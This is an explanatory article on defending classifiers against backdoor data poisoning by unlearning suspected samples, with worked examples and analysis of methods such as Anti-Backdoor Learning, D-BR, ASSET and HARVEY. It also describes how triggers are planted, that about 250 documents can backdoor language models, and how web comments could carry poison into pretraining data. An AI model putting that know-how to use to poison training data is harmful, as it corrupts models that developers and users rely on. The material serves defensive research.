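# Training a classifier on trusted samples while penalising its fit to suspected poisoned samples

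## Poisoned training data and the idea of unlearning suspected samples

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model that works by getting altered or mislabelled examples into its training data. The attacker does not need access to the finished model, and developers who gather images and text from the open web can't inspect every item. Many defences look for the poisoned samples and remove them. Another approach, which researchers usually call unlearning, keeps the suspected samples and trains the classifier to predict trusted samples well while giving the suspected samples' labels a low probability.

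### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and computes one number for each class. These raw scores, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a classifier has three classes, stop signs, speed limits and warning signs, and its logits for a picture of a stop sign are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which here is "stop".

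Cross-entropy loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the sample's label. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. With the label "stop", the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If the same picture were labelled "warning", the loss would be 2.41. The loss is zero when the model gives the label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

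Training lowers the average loss through many small changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases, and a step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) gives the gradient for each logit as the probability minus one for the label's class and the probability itself for every other class. For the stop sign, these values are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. If training could move the logits directly, with a learning rate of 1, a descent step would raise the label's logit by 0.335 and lower the other two by 0.245 and 0.090. Gradient ascent adds the gradient instead, which raises the loss.

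| | Logits (stop, speed limit, warning) | Probability of "stop" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| After one descent step | 2.335, 0.755, −0.090 | 0.772 | 0.26 |
| After one ascent step | 1.665, 1.245, 0.090 | 0.537 | 0.62 |

In practice, training changes the logits only by changing the parameters, which all inputs share. A step that changes the scores for one image therefore changes the scores for others too. Because of this, a defender can hope to undo a learned rule with only a few examples of it, but the defence can also damage predictions that were fine before.

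### A patch in the corner

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They took 500 images, turned about three of the 1,024 pixels in each (0.3%) white at the bottom right, and relabelled all 500 as class zero. A classifier trained on this data learns to tell the ten classes apart, but it also learns that a white corner means class zero. The white patch is the trigger, class zero is the target class, and the poisoning rate is 1%.

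*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack and showed why ordinary testing misses it. The researchers used a single bright pixel as the trigger in a handwritten-digit classifier and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then attacked a road-sign classifier, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note that showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Each version of the classifier labelled more than 90% of the stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

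Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) computes attack success rate by adding the trigger to every test image outside the target class. Without this exclusion, a correctly classified image from the target class would count as a successful attack. For example, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them in class zero. If class zero is the target, the trigger is added to the other 9,000, and a model that assigns 8,910 of those to class zero has an attack success rate of 99%. A lower rate means that the model assigns fewer triggered images to the target class, but it may still misclassify the rest.

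Clean accuracy does little to reveal backdoors, even when there are several. When Alex and colleagues poisoned each of three image datasets with several different attacks at once, clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point on each.

### How much poison an attack needs

A backdoor attack can succeed by poisoning a small share of the training data. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 at a range of poisoning rates and reported that four of them reached nearly 100% success with 0.5% of the training images poisoned, or 250 images. Later work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with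 training data that grew in proportion to the model. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate whether an outsider could get 250 documents into such a dataset by one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training sets draw on. When they replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9% of the insertions survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed one open training pipeline's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of pages. They estimate that an attacker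 who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which is within the reach of automated commenting.

This was a simulation (the researchers posted nothing on live sites), and the figure depends on one set of filters, but it is still fairly strong evidence that strangers can place text in training data. Text that gets in won't necessarily affect the model. When Graf and colleagues trained models on poisoned data that favoured one brand over another, the largest model's preference shifted by 19 percentage points at the highest dose, but ordinary instruction tuning afterwards cut the shift to 2.6 points. That poison was a general bias with no trigger, so we can infer little from the result about how well a backdoor would last.

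### Why deleting the flagged samples may not be enough

Deletion would solve the problem if a developer could find every poisoned sample and had the resources to retrain, but the list is likely to be incomplete. Goel and colleagues deleted varying fractions of their 500 patched images and retrained from scratch. The new models did no better on triggered images when less than 80% of the patched images were deleted. With 70% deleted, 150 patched images remained among almost 50,000, which was enough for the new model to learn the backdoor.

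*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the regularity of the poisoned data. All the poisoned images share one pattern and one label, so a model can learn the association from a few cases and apply it to any image with the patch. By contrast, a randomly mislabelled photograph left in the training data may teach the model a wrong answer for that photograph, but it doesn't affect the model's answers for other images.

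The other difficulty is that removing a file from the dataset doesn't change the parameters of a model that has already learned the rule. Li and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a patch attack on 10% of CIFAR-10. They set aside a fifth of the training data as suspect and continued training the backdoored model on the rest, which lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 99.12%. Retraining from scratch without the suspect fifth lowered it to 11.21%, and gradient ascent on the suspect samples lowered it to 3.04%, with clean accuracy at 86.11%. These results cover one attack, with an unusually large suspected set, and retraining evidently achieved most of the reduction. But retraining requires a full training run and discards any information the flagged samples contain about the attack.

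Correctly flagged samples may reveal a good deal, because each one shows the trigger next to the attacker's label. Goel and colleagues found one method, selective synaptic dampening, that could remove the patch backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images known. It shrinks the parameters that matter far more to the flagged samples than to the rest, and involves no gradient ascent. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points on average. Still, the result shows that a partial list can be enough in principle, if the defence uses the list for something other than deletion.

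### The two-part objective

Training against the suspected samples is a more direct way to use them. The defender splits the data into a trusted set and a suspected set, and looks for parameters that make the mean loss on the trusted set small and the mean loss on the suspected set large. As a formula, training minimises

J(θ) = L_trusted(θ) − λ · L_suspected(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, each L is the mean cross-entropy loss over the set in question, and λ is the penalty weight, a number of zero or more that sets how much the suspected set counts against the trusted set. Li and colleagues used this objective in 2021 with λ equal to 1. It remains in common use: Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Shift the Trigger*, describe it as a typical way to remove a backdoor from a text classifier. Each training step is descent on the trusted samples and ascent on the suspected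 ones, added together. With λ at zero the second term vanishes, and what remains is plain deletion.

In the road sign example, suppose the trusted set is one ordinary stop sign, with its loss of 0.41, and the suspected set is one stop sign with a sticker, which the attacker has labelled "speed limit". A backdoored model might give that false label a probability of 0.94, for a loss of 0.06. With λ at 1, the objective is 0.41 − 0.06 = 0.35. If training lowers the probability of the false label to 0.10, the loss on the suspected sample rises to 2.30 and the objective falls to −1.89, provided the loss on the ordinary stop sign is unchanged. The objective has no lower bound, so further training can keep reducing it.

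The formula averages over each set separately, so λ weights the sets rather than individual samples. With 49,500 trusted samples, 500 suspected ones and λ at 1, each suspected sample has 99 times the weight of a trusted one. Mistakes in the split can therefore seriously harm the model, whichever method the defender uses. A clean sample wrongly suspected (a false positive) pushes the model away from a correct answer with that extra weight. If a poisoned sample is wrongly trusted (a false negative), it continues to reinforce the backdoor while the penalty counteracts it.

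### How this differs from privacy unlearning

In privacy research, "unlearning" has a different aim. Privacy laws in several places give people a right to have their data erased, but a model trained on that data may retain traces of it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of privacy unlearning as a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the erased data, which may be perfectly good data. Retraining from scratch gives the ideal result, and the research problem is to get close to it with less computation.

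That ideal does not suit poisoned data. Goel and colleagues showed experimentally that a model retrained without the flagged samples may still have a backdoor, so the defender has no reason to imitate it. The defender wants a model that classifies triggered inputs correctly, even when some of the poisoned samples were never found. The defender does not need to hide that the flagged samples were in the training set.

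The difference matters particularly for gradient ascent. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) considers requests to forget samples chosen at random from clean data. A model retrained without those samples should do about as well on them as on any other new data. The paper proves that, for n forgotten samples, the chance that the model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new data by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 samples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is under 1.4%. If the retrained model would classify 90% of new images correctly, it would therefore classify roughly 90% of the forgotten ones correctly, whereas gradient ascent drives the model to get them wrong. In most of the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, ascent either left the model almost unchanged or broke it.

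This objection is much weaker when the samples really are poisoned. If a frog with a white patch is labelled "aeroplane", a sound model should give that label a very low probability. Its loss on the sample should therefore be high, so ascent at least moves the loss in the right direction. The criticism from privacy unlearning still applies in full to clean samples that end up in the suspected set by mistake, because their labels are correct and a sound model would have a low loss on them.

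## How training procedures choose the two sets and apply the penalty

The two-part objective requires a trusted set and a suspected set, but a defender usually starts with a single dataset and does not know which samples, if any, an attacker has altered. Methods differ in the signals they use to split the data, when they start applying the penalty, and how long they apply it.

A trusted set can be verified or inferred. A verified set holds samples that someone has inspected or that came from a source the attacker could not reach. An inferred set holds samples from the possibly poisoned dataset that look clean by some measure. ASSET, a detection method from 2023, starts from a verified set, while Anti-Backdoor Learning, D-BR, Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning, CLIP-Guided Defense and HARVEY infer theirs. Papers often label an inferred set "clean" in their formulas, although it may still contain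 thousands of poisoned samples.

### Samples that the model learns quickly

Anti-Backdoor Learning (Li et al., 2021) relies on how quickly a network learns a backdoor. The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a network normally. For every attack, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The regularity of poisoned data would help explain this speed. The network learned the backdoor somewhat more slowly under two attacks that target its internal features.

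The simplest method is to train for a while and then pick the samples with the lowest loss, but this also picks up clean images, because the network has by then learned many of the easier ones. In a test at epoch 20 against a patch attack on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the images picked this way were poisoned.

They therefore changed the loss for the early epochs. If ℓ is a sample's cross-entropy loss and γ is a threshold, training minimises the average of

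sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

over the whole dataset. Above the threshold the sign is positive, and training lowers the loss as usual. Below it the sign is negative, and the same step becomes gradient ascent, which pushes the loss back up. The researchers set γ to 0.5, which corresponds to a label probability of about 0.61. Clean samples tend to hover around that level, while poisoned samples drop well below it. Part of the reason is probably that the push back up is weak for a sample that has already gone far past the threshold. The gradient for the label's logit is −0.39 at the threshold but only −0.01 once the label's probability reaches 0.99.

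With this loss, the 500 images with the lowest loss at epoch 20 (1% of CIFAR-10) were all poisoned. The result was the same on two other image datasets and with thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5, though all these tests used the same patch attack. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker might find a way to keep the loss on poisoned samples high, and left the question open.

The published formula has two stages, but the schedule they actually ran on CIFAR-10 had a long stretch of ordinary training in between:

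| Epochs | Images | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | All 50,000 | Sign-switching loss, learning rate 0.1; the 500 images with the lowest loss then become the suspected set |
| 21–80 | All 50,000, including the suspected ones | Ordinary training, to recover clean accuracy |
| 81–100 | 49,500 trusted, 500 suspected | Two-part objective with λ = 1, learning rate 0.0001 |

So the network trains long enough to learn the backdoor before the penalty begins, and training then applies the penalty at a thousandth of the initial learning rate.

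The trusted set here still contains poisoned images. If the attacker has poisoned 5,000 images and the defender isolates 500 of them, the other 4,500 stay in the trusted set, where they make up 9% of the images and keep reinforcing the backdoor. The penalty can still outweigh this effect, because the suspected images have a combined weight of 1, while the 4,500 have a combined weight of 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09. If the gradients are of similar size, ascent outweighs descent on the poisoned images by about 11 to 1.

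Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reran Anti-Backdoor Learning and found the threshold harder to choose than the original tests suggested. The best value depended on the attack, because networks learn some triggers faster than others. They tried six thresholds between 0 and 0.5 and reported the best result. A real defender could not choose a threshold this way, since measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

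### Samples whose features move

Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, proposed another signal in 2022. Before a network computes its logits, it turns the image into a long list of numbers, called features. In a backdoored network, images with the trigger have similar features whatever they depict, because the trigger dominates. Rotating the image disturbs the trigger, and the features then move towards those of the object's real class. The features of a clean image move much less. Chen and colleagues measure the movement as

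Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of image x, τ(x) is the same image after a rotation and a further geometric distortion, and the double bars mean the length of the difference between the two lists.

To split the data, the defender trains a network on the whole dataset for a few epochs and computes Δ for every sample. The 20% of samples with the smallest Δ become the trusted set, and the 5% with the largest become the suspected set. The remaining 75% are left as uncertain. On CIFAR-10, that gives 10,000 trusted images, 2,500 suspected ones and 37,500 uncertain ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning has no uncertain group and treats every sample outside the suspected set as trusted. Leaving out the uncertain samples should make both sets purer, but it excludes most of the data.

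D-BR ("distinguishment and backdoor removal") applies this split to a network that has already learned the backdoor. It alternates one epoch of gradient ascent on the suspected samples with one epoch of ordinary training on the trusted samples, starting with the ascent. It does not use the uncertain samples at this stage. Because the scheme has no λ, the balance between ascent and ordinary training depends on the learning rate and the number of steps in each epoch. With equal batch sizes, an epoch on 10,000 trusted images has four times as many steps as an epoch on 2,500 suspected ones.

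Chen and colleagues compared this alternation with each step alone over 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. Ascent alone removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy kept falling, so the defender would have to stop at the right moment. Ordinary training on the trusted set alone kept clean accuracy high but barely weakened the backdoor. With alternation, clean accuracy settled at a high level and the backdoor's success rate at a low one.

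They describe Anti-Backdoor Learning as an example of ascent alone, although its published objective includes a term for the trusted set. But the account of its schedule mentions only the isolated images for the last 20 epochs, and Zhao and Wressnegger also unlearned only the isolated images, for five epochs, when they reran it. The method may therefore omit the trusted-set term in practice, in which case the 11-to-1 calculation above would not apply, because no term would counteract the ascent.

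The same 2022 paper's second method, D-ST, does use the two-part objective. It trains a new network from scratch, starting with the part that produces the features. This part learns to produce similar features for different versions of the same picture, using labels only for the trusted samples. D-ST then trains the final classifying layer on the trusted loss minus λ times the suspected loss, with λ at 0.001. With these set sizes, each suspected image has 1/250 the weight of a trusted one, compared with 99 times under the published formula for Anti-Backdoor Learning. Both papers reported good results, so a value of λ evidently means little without the learning rate, the set sizes and the part of the network that the penalty can change.

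How well the feature signal works depends on the network and the attack. Chen and colleagues used a network called ResNet-18 and reported that both of their selected sets were nearly 100% pure in most cases. In 2025 Zhao and Wressnegger applied the D-ST split to CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. For a patch attack and ResNet-18, the share of poisoned images in the trusted set rounded to zero. With a smaller network it was 9.96%, so the split was no better than picking images at random. For an attack called WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, the share was 8.31% even with ResNet-18.

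### Flagging with a second model

Anti-Backdoor Learning and D-BR both let the main network learn the backdoor before they try to remove it. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024) instead uses a separate, much weaker network to flag samples while the main one trains. (This Li is not the lead author of Anti-Backdoor Learning.) The method is for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The defender takes a transformer already trained on other images and adapts it to a dataset that may be poisoned.

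The weak network is the first layer of that transformer with a classifier on top. The defender trains it for ten epochs on the doubtful dataset. One layer is generally enough to pick up a trigger but not to recognise most objects, so the weak network tends to be confident about poisoned images and unsure about clean ones. Its confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. The defender then stops training it and uses it as a filter for the main network, as follows:

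1. For each batch of training images, the weak network computes its confidence in every image.
2. The main network trains normally on the images with confidence below 0.95.
3. The other images go into a queue. They have no effect on the main network's ordinary training step.
4. When the queue holds a full batch, the main network takes a step of gradient ascent on it, and those images leave the queue. The size of the step depends on the loss from the previous queued batch.

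The third step is important. Li tested a version in which the main network also trained normally on the flagged images, so it kept learning and unlearning them. Against a white-patch attack, clean accuracy fell from 98.19% to 81.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.35% to 28.85% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Unlike a fixed isolation rate, a confidence threshold lets the suspected set grow with the amount of poison. Li compared the two on CIFAR-10. When 20% of the images were poisoned, isolating a fixed 10% had to miss at least half of the poisoned images, while the threshold missed 5.17%. But the threshold also flagged 4.71% of the clean images, and such errors make up more of the suspected set when poison is rare. At a poisoning rate of 2%, it caught about 750 of the 1,000 poisoned images but also flagged nearly 4,500 clean ones, so about 86% of the suspected set was clean.

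The signal also depends on clean images being hard to learn. On a dataset of German road signs, the single layer became confident about many clean images too. Li used a threshold of 0.998 there, but the method still did worse than on the other datasets. The method was also less effective against WaNet, a relatively weak attack in these tests, because a single layer learns a weak backdoor less readily.

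The weak network learns about the task only from the doubtful dataset. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds information from CLIP, a public model that was trained on a very large number of images paired with text and that the attacker is less likely to control. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on the defender's data. If a frog is labelled "aeroplane", CLIP will probably give that label a low probability, whether or not the picture contains a trigger.

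This check cannot detect a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that really belong to the target class. Xu and colleagues therefore score each sample with two cross-entropy losses. One comes from CLIP and the other from the defender's own classifier after five epochs of ordinary training, when a very low loss suggests a shortcut, much as in Anti-Backdoor Learning.

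The procedure ranks all the samples on each score. The suspected set contains any sample in the top 10% on the CLIP score or the bottom 10% on the classifier's score. The trusted set, about 70% of the data, contains any sample outside both the top 20% on the CLIP score and the bottom 20% on the classifier's score. Samples in neither set form a mixed group.

These cut-offs guarantee many false positives. The rule always flags at least 10% of the data, even if nobody has poisoned it. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, most attacks poisoned 5% of the images, so at least half of the suspected set must have been clean in those cases.

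The training loss has features that could soften such mistakes. Starting from a classifier trained on all the data, Xu and colleagues minimise

L_relearn + 0.025 · L_unlearn + 0.0005 · L_distil

with a learning rate of 0.01. L_relearn is the cross-entropy loss on the trusted set. L_unlearn is the penalty on the suspected set, with a small constant ε inside the logarithm to keep it finite. The formulas add up the losses in each set instead of averaging them, so, taken literally, a suspected sample has a fortieth of the weight of a trusted one. L_distil measures how far the classifier's probabilities on suspected samples are from CLIP's. Gradient ascent only pushes the classifier away from a label, but this term also gives it something to move towards. For a clean sample flagged by mistake, that will often be the correct class. Training stops early if clean accuracy falls below a set level,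 which presumably requires some samples with labels that the defender believes.

CLIP's score helps only if CLIP is reasonably good at the task. On a dataset of house-number photographs, CLIP classified only 13.4% of the images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and one attack still succeeded every time after the defence. Two other attacks there largely failed, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the classifier's own score. They also tried a CLIP model with a backdoor that used the same trigger and target class as the poisoned dataset. The defence still worked, though the trigger was a simple patch that the classifier's own score could detect.

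In the same paper, Xu and colleagues compared inferred sets with verified ones. They took existing defences that normally need verified clean data, equal to about 5% of the training set, and gave them the inferred 70% instead. Mode connectivity repair, which searches for a clean model on a path between trained ones, had an average attack success rate against two standard attacks of 51.1% with the verified data and 1.4% with the inferred data. The rate for I-BAU, which trains a model to resist the most damaging trigger it can construct, rose from 16.5% to 25.7%. A large set with a little poison in it can evidently be more useful than a small clean one, but this depends on how the defence uses the data.

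### Opposed losses as a detector

The defender can also use opposed losses only to find the poisoned samples. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) train a detector this way, delete the samples it flags and train a new classifier on the rest. Gradient ascent may ruin the detector's ability to classify ordinary images, but this does not matter because the detector is used only to flag samples.

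ASSET needs a small verified set, which its developers call the base set. They suggest that a defender could get one by manual inspection or automatic screening. In their own tests they used 1,000 images from the benchmark's test data, without labels. The detector takes a descent step on some base images, then an ascent step on some images from the doubtful dataset, and repeats. The loss for the descent step is the variance of an image's logits:

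L_var = (1/k) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

where k is the number of classes, zᵢ is the logit for class i and z̄ is the mean of the logits. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the variance is 2/3. If they are all equal, the variance is zero and every class has the same probability. This loss contains no logarithm. It also differs from the trusted loss in the two-part objective, because it trains the detector to have no preference among the classes instead of to predict the right one.

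For the ascent step, ASSET uses the cross-entropy loss if the doubtful data has labels, and the logit variance if it does not. The only logarithm in the cross-entropy loss is the one in its standard definition, and ASSET adds nothing to the loss to limit the penalty.

Clean images in the doubtful dataset resemble the base images, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. With ten classes, a detector that gives every label the same probability, 0.1, has a loss of 2.30, and the clean images end up near that value. Nothing in the base set resembles the poisoned images, so their loss rises well above 2.30. Pan and colleagues alternate the steps because optimising both losses together was unstable. They observed that alternating was stable but did not prove that it must be.

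In its simplest form, this procedure fails when poison is rare or when the network learns the backdoor slowly. With little poison, clean images dominate the ascent steps. A slowly learned backdoor requires longer training, during which the detector may memorise which images came from which set. ASSET therefore uses an inner loop to select images before each ascent step. The loop trains a small two-layer network on features from a backdoored model to output 0 for base images and 1 for images from the doubtful dataset. The network can't reliably tell which set a clean image came from, because clean images occur in both, but it can become confident about the poisoned ones. ASSET then applies gradient ascent only to the images with unusually confident outputs.

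At the end, the detector computes the loss for every sample in the doubtful dataset. ASSET sets aside the half with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the other half and flags any sample whose loss is very unlikely under that curve. The defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate, but the method assumes it is no more than half.

HARVEY, introduced by Zhao and Wressnegger in 2025, also trains a model only to sort the data, but this reference model learns the poisoned samples and unlearns the clean ones, reversing the usual roles. They argue that a backdoor is much easier to learn than the real task, so a model that specialises in the backdoor should separate the samples better than one that specialises in clean data. Reversing the roles also lets HARVEY start without any verified samples.

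The measure it uses for sorting is called reverse cross-entropy. For a sample whose label has probability p, it equals C · (1 − p), where C is a constant, so it runs from 0 to C and cannot grow without limit. HARVEY works in four stages:

1. It trains a model on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. The half of the samples with the lowest reverse cross-entropy become the first training subset, which should have a higher share of poison than the full dataset.
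2. It starts a new reference model and trains it for 20 rounds. Each round has ten epochs of learning on the current subset, using the sign-switching loss from Anti-Backdoor Learning with a threshold of 0.01. One epoch of gradient ascent follows on the samples that currently look clean, with a weight of 0.01. The model then scores the whole dataset again. Samples below C/2 count as poisoned, and the lower-scoring half of them form the next subset, topped up so that no class disappears.
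3. It takes the samples that still count as poisoned after the last round and splits them again with the reference model from the first round.
4. It discards the samples that both models place on the poisoned side, and trains a new classifier normally on everything else for 100 epochs.

In the second stage, the ascent penalty applies to a clean-looking sample only while the reference model classifies it correctly. The third stage is necessary because the last reference model is so specialised that it also gives low scores to most clean images from the target class, whose labels match the attacker's. The first-round model can still distinguish many of these images from poisoned ones.

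A score of C/2 means that the label has a probability of one half, whatever the value of C. This helps with a small inconsistency in the paper, which gives settings that imply a C/2 of about 5.76 but states a threshold of 4.6052. Zhao and Wressnegger also report that clean accuracy drops if HARVEY sorts by ordinary cross-entropy instead. But both measures fall as the label's probability rises, so they put samples in exactly the same order, and only the cut-off changed. They set it at a cross-entropy of 5, so any sample with a label probability above about 0.7% counted as poisoned. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from the cut-off alone, which weakens the paper's comparison of the two measures.

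HARVEY's sorting worked well in tests. In one test with ResNet-18, 10% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned by blending a faint picture into them. HARVEY removed all 5,000 poisoned images, but it also discarded about 2,200 clean ones, or 5% of the clean data.

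## Mathematical analysis of why the penalty can grow without limit

The two-part objective generally has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it long after the backdoor has gone, without improving the classifier. Defences therefore need limits on gradient ascent from outside the objective, such as low learning rates, alternation with ordinary training or early stopping.

### Scaling up the last layer

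A classifier's last layer computes the logits by multiplying the features by weights and adding constants. Multiplying all these weights and constants by a positive number s multiplies every logit by s. The highest logit stays the highest, so no prediction changes, but the probabilities become more extreme as s grows.

Suppose the road-sign classifier gives two images the same logits, 2 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning". One is a trusted stop sign with the correct label. The other is a suspected stop sign with a sticker, which the attacker labelled "speed limit". The backdoor has already gone, because the classifier predicts "stop" for both. With λ at 1, scaling has this effect:

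| s | Logits | Trusted loss | Suspected loss | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | 1.41 | −1 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.14 | 2.14 | −2 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.007 | 5.007 | −5 |
| 20 | 40, 20, 0 | almost 0 | 20 | −20 |

The two losses differ by exactly the gap between the logits for "stop" and "speed limit", so the objective here equals −s. It falls without limit as s grows, although the classifier makes the same predictions in every row.

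The argument does not depend on these numbers. For any sample, let m be the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the sample's label. It is negative if the classifier predicts the label and positive if the label loses to another class. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, a paper on unlearning in language models, prove that the cross-entropy loss always satisfies

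m ≤ loss ≤ ln(1 + C·eᵐ)

where C is the number of classes. Scaling replaces m with s·m. If m is negative, the upper bound shrinks towards zero. If m is positive, the loss lies between s·m and s·m + ln(1 + C), so it grows in proportion to s, give or take a constant. The objective therefore falls without end, for any λ above zero, if the classifier gets every trusted sample right and at least one suspected label is losing. A network flexible enough to fit its training data can usually reach such a state.

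A few mistakes on the trusted set would not prevent this. Suppose the classifier gets 2% of the trusted samples wrong, and in each case the correct label scores 3 below the highest-scoring label. The trusted loss then eventually rises by 0.06 for each unit of s. If the suspected labels score an average of 3 below the highest-scoring label, the suspected loss rises by 3 per unit, so the objective still falls by 2.94.

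Zhao and colleagues make a shorter argument in the slides for their 2026 paper. They let the trusted loss go to zero and observe that ascent has no stopping point, so the loss on the poisoned samples can grow to infinity. Scaling adds an explicit path along which the trusted loss goes to zero while the poisoned loss grows to infinity. It also shows that the objective itself causes the problem, whichever algorithm minimises it.

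Neither argument shows that training will follow such a path. While the backdoor is intact, the suspected labels have the highest logits, so scaling up the last layer would only bring their loss closer to zero. Gradient ascent must raise another class's logit above the suspected label's before scaling can increase the loss.

### How hard ascent pushes on the suspected label

The loss on a suspected sample is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, minus the logit of the sample's label. Its gradient with respect to that logit is p − 1, where p is the label's probability. If a gradient ascent step could change the logits directly, it would lower the label's logit by the learning rate times 1 − p and raise the other logits by the same amount in total. In the two-part objective, these changes are also multiplied by λ.

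The push is only 0.001 at p = 0.999, when the backdoor is intact, but rises to 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a different unlearning loss, criticises gradient ascent because the push is weak when the model is confident and needs a strong correction, yet close to its maximum once the model has stopped predicting the label.

Ordinary training has the same factor of 1 − p with the opposite sign. This factor scales the updates, and it shrinks as ordinary training raises p but grows towards its limit of 1 as ascent lowers p.

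In a two-class classifier where the suspected label starts at p = 0.999, gradient ascent applied directly to the logits with a learning rate of 1 takes roughly 500 steps to bring p down to 0.5. Four more steps bring it below 0.002. After that, every step adds almost 2 to the loss for as long as training continues. A defender who raises the learning rate to get past the slow start will therefore be making very large updates once the backdoor is gone.

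The trusted term offers little resistance at that point. If a trusted sample's label has a probability of 0.999, the gradient of its loss with respect to that label's logit has magnitude 0.001, about a thousandth of the gradient from an equally weighted suspected sample with p near zero. The trusted sample's gradient becomes large only after the model's prediction for it has got worse.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, worked out how fast ascent alone moves a two-class linear classifier. They assumed that there were no more forgotten samples than input dimensions and that the samples were nearly unrelated to one another. Under these assumptions, the change in the samples' logits grows in proportion to the number of steps. They also tested ascent together with a trusted loss on artificial data, and the model's predictions on trusted inputs still moved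 further and further from those of a retrained model.

### When a clean sample is in the suspected set

So far the suspected labels have been wrong. A false positive has a correct label, and other samples like it are probably in the trusted set. Suppose a correctly labelled photograph of a frog ends up in the suspected set, and the classifier cannot tell it apart from a group of trusted frog photographs. It must then give the label "frog" the same probability p for all of them. If the trusted frogs have a combined weight of a in the objective and the suspected ones have a combined weight of b, their contribution is

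−a·ln p + b·ln p = −(a − b)·ln p

If a is larger, the contribution is lowest at p = 1, where it is zero. If b is larger, the contribution falls without limit as p approaches zero. The net push on the "frog" logit is (a − b)(1 − p). Because this has the same direction at every p, the two sides never balance at an intermediate probability, and even a slight excess of weight on one side decides the outcome completely. If a and b are equal, these photographs have no effect on training.

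Because the formula averages the trusted and suspected sets separately, b can easily be larger. With the set sizes and λ that Li and colleagues chose for Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10, one wrongly suspected frog image cancels exactly 99 trusted ones, so the objective pushes p towards 0 if the trusted set contains 98 similar frog images and towards 1 if it contains 100.

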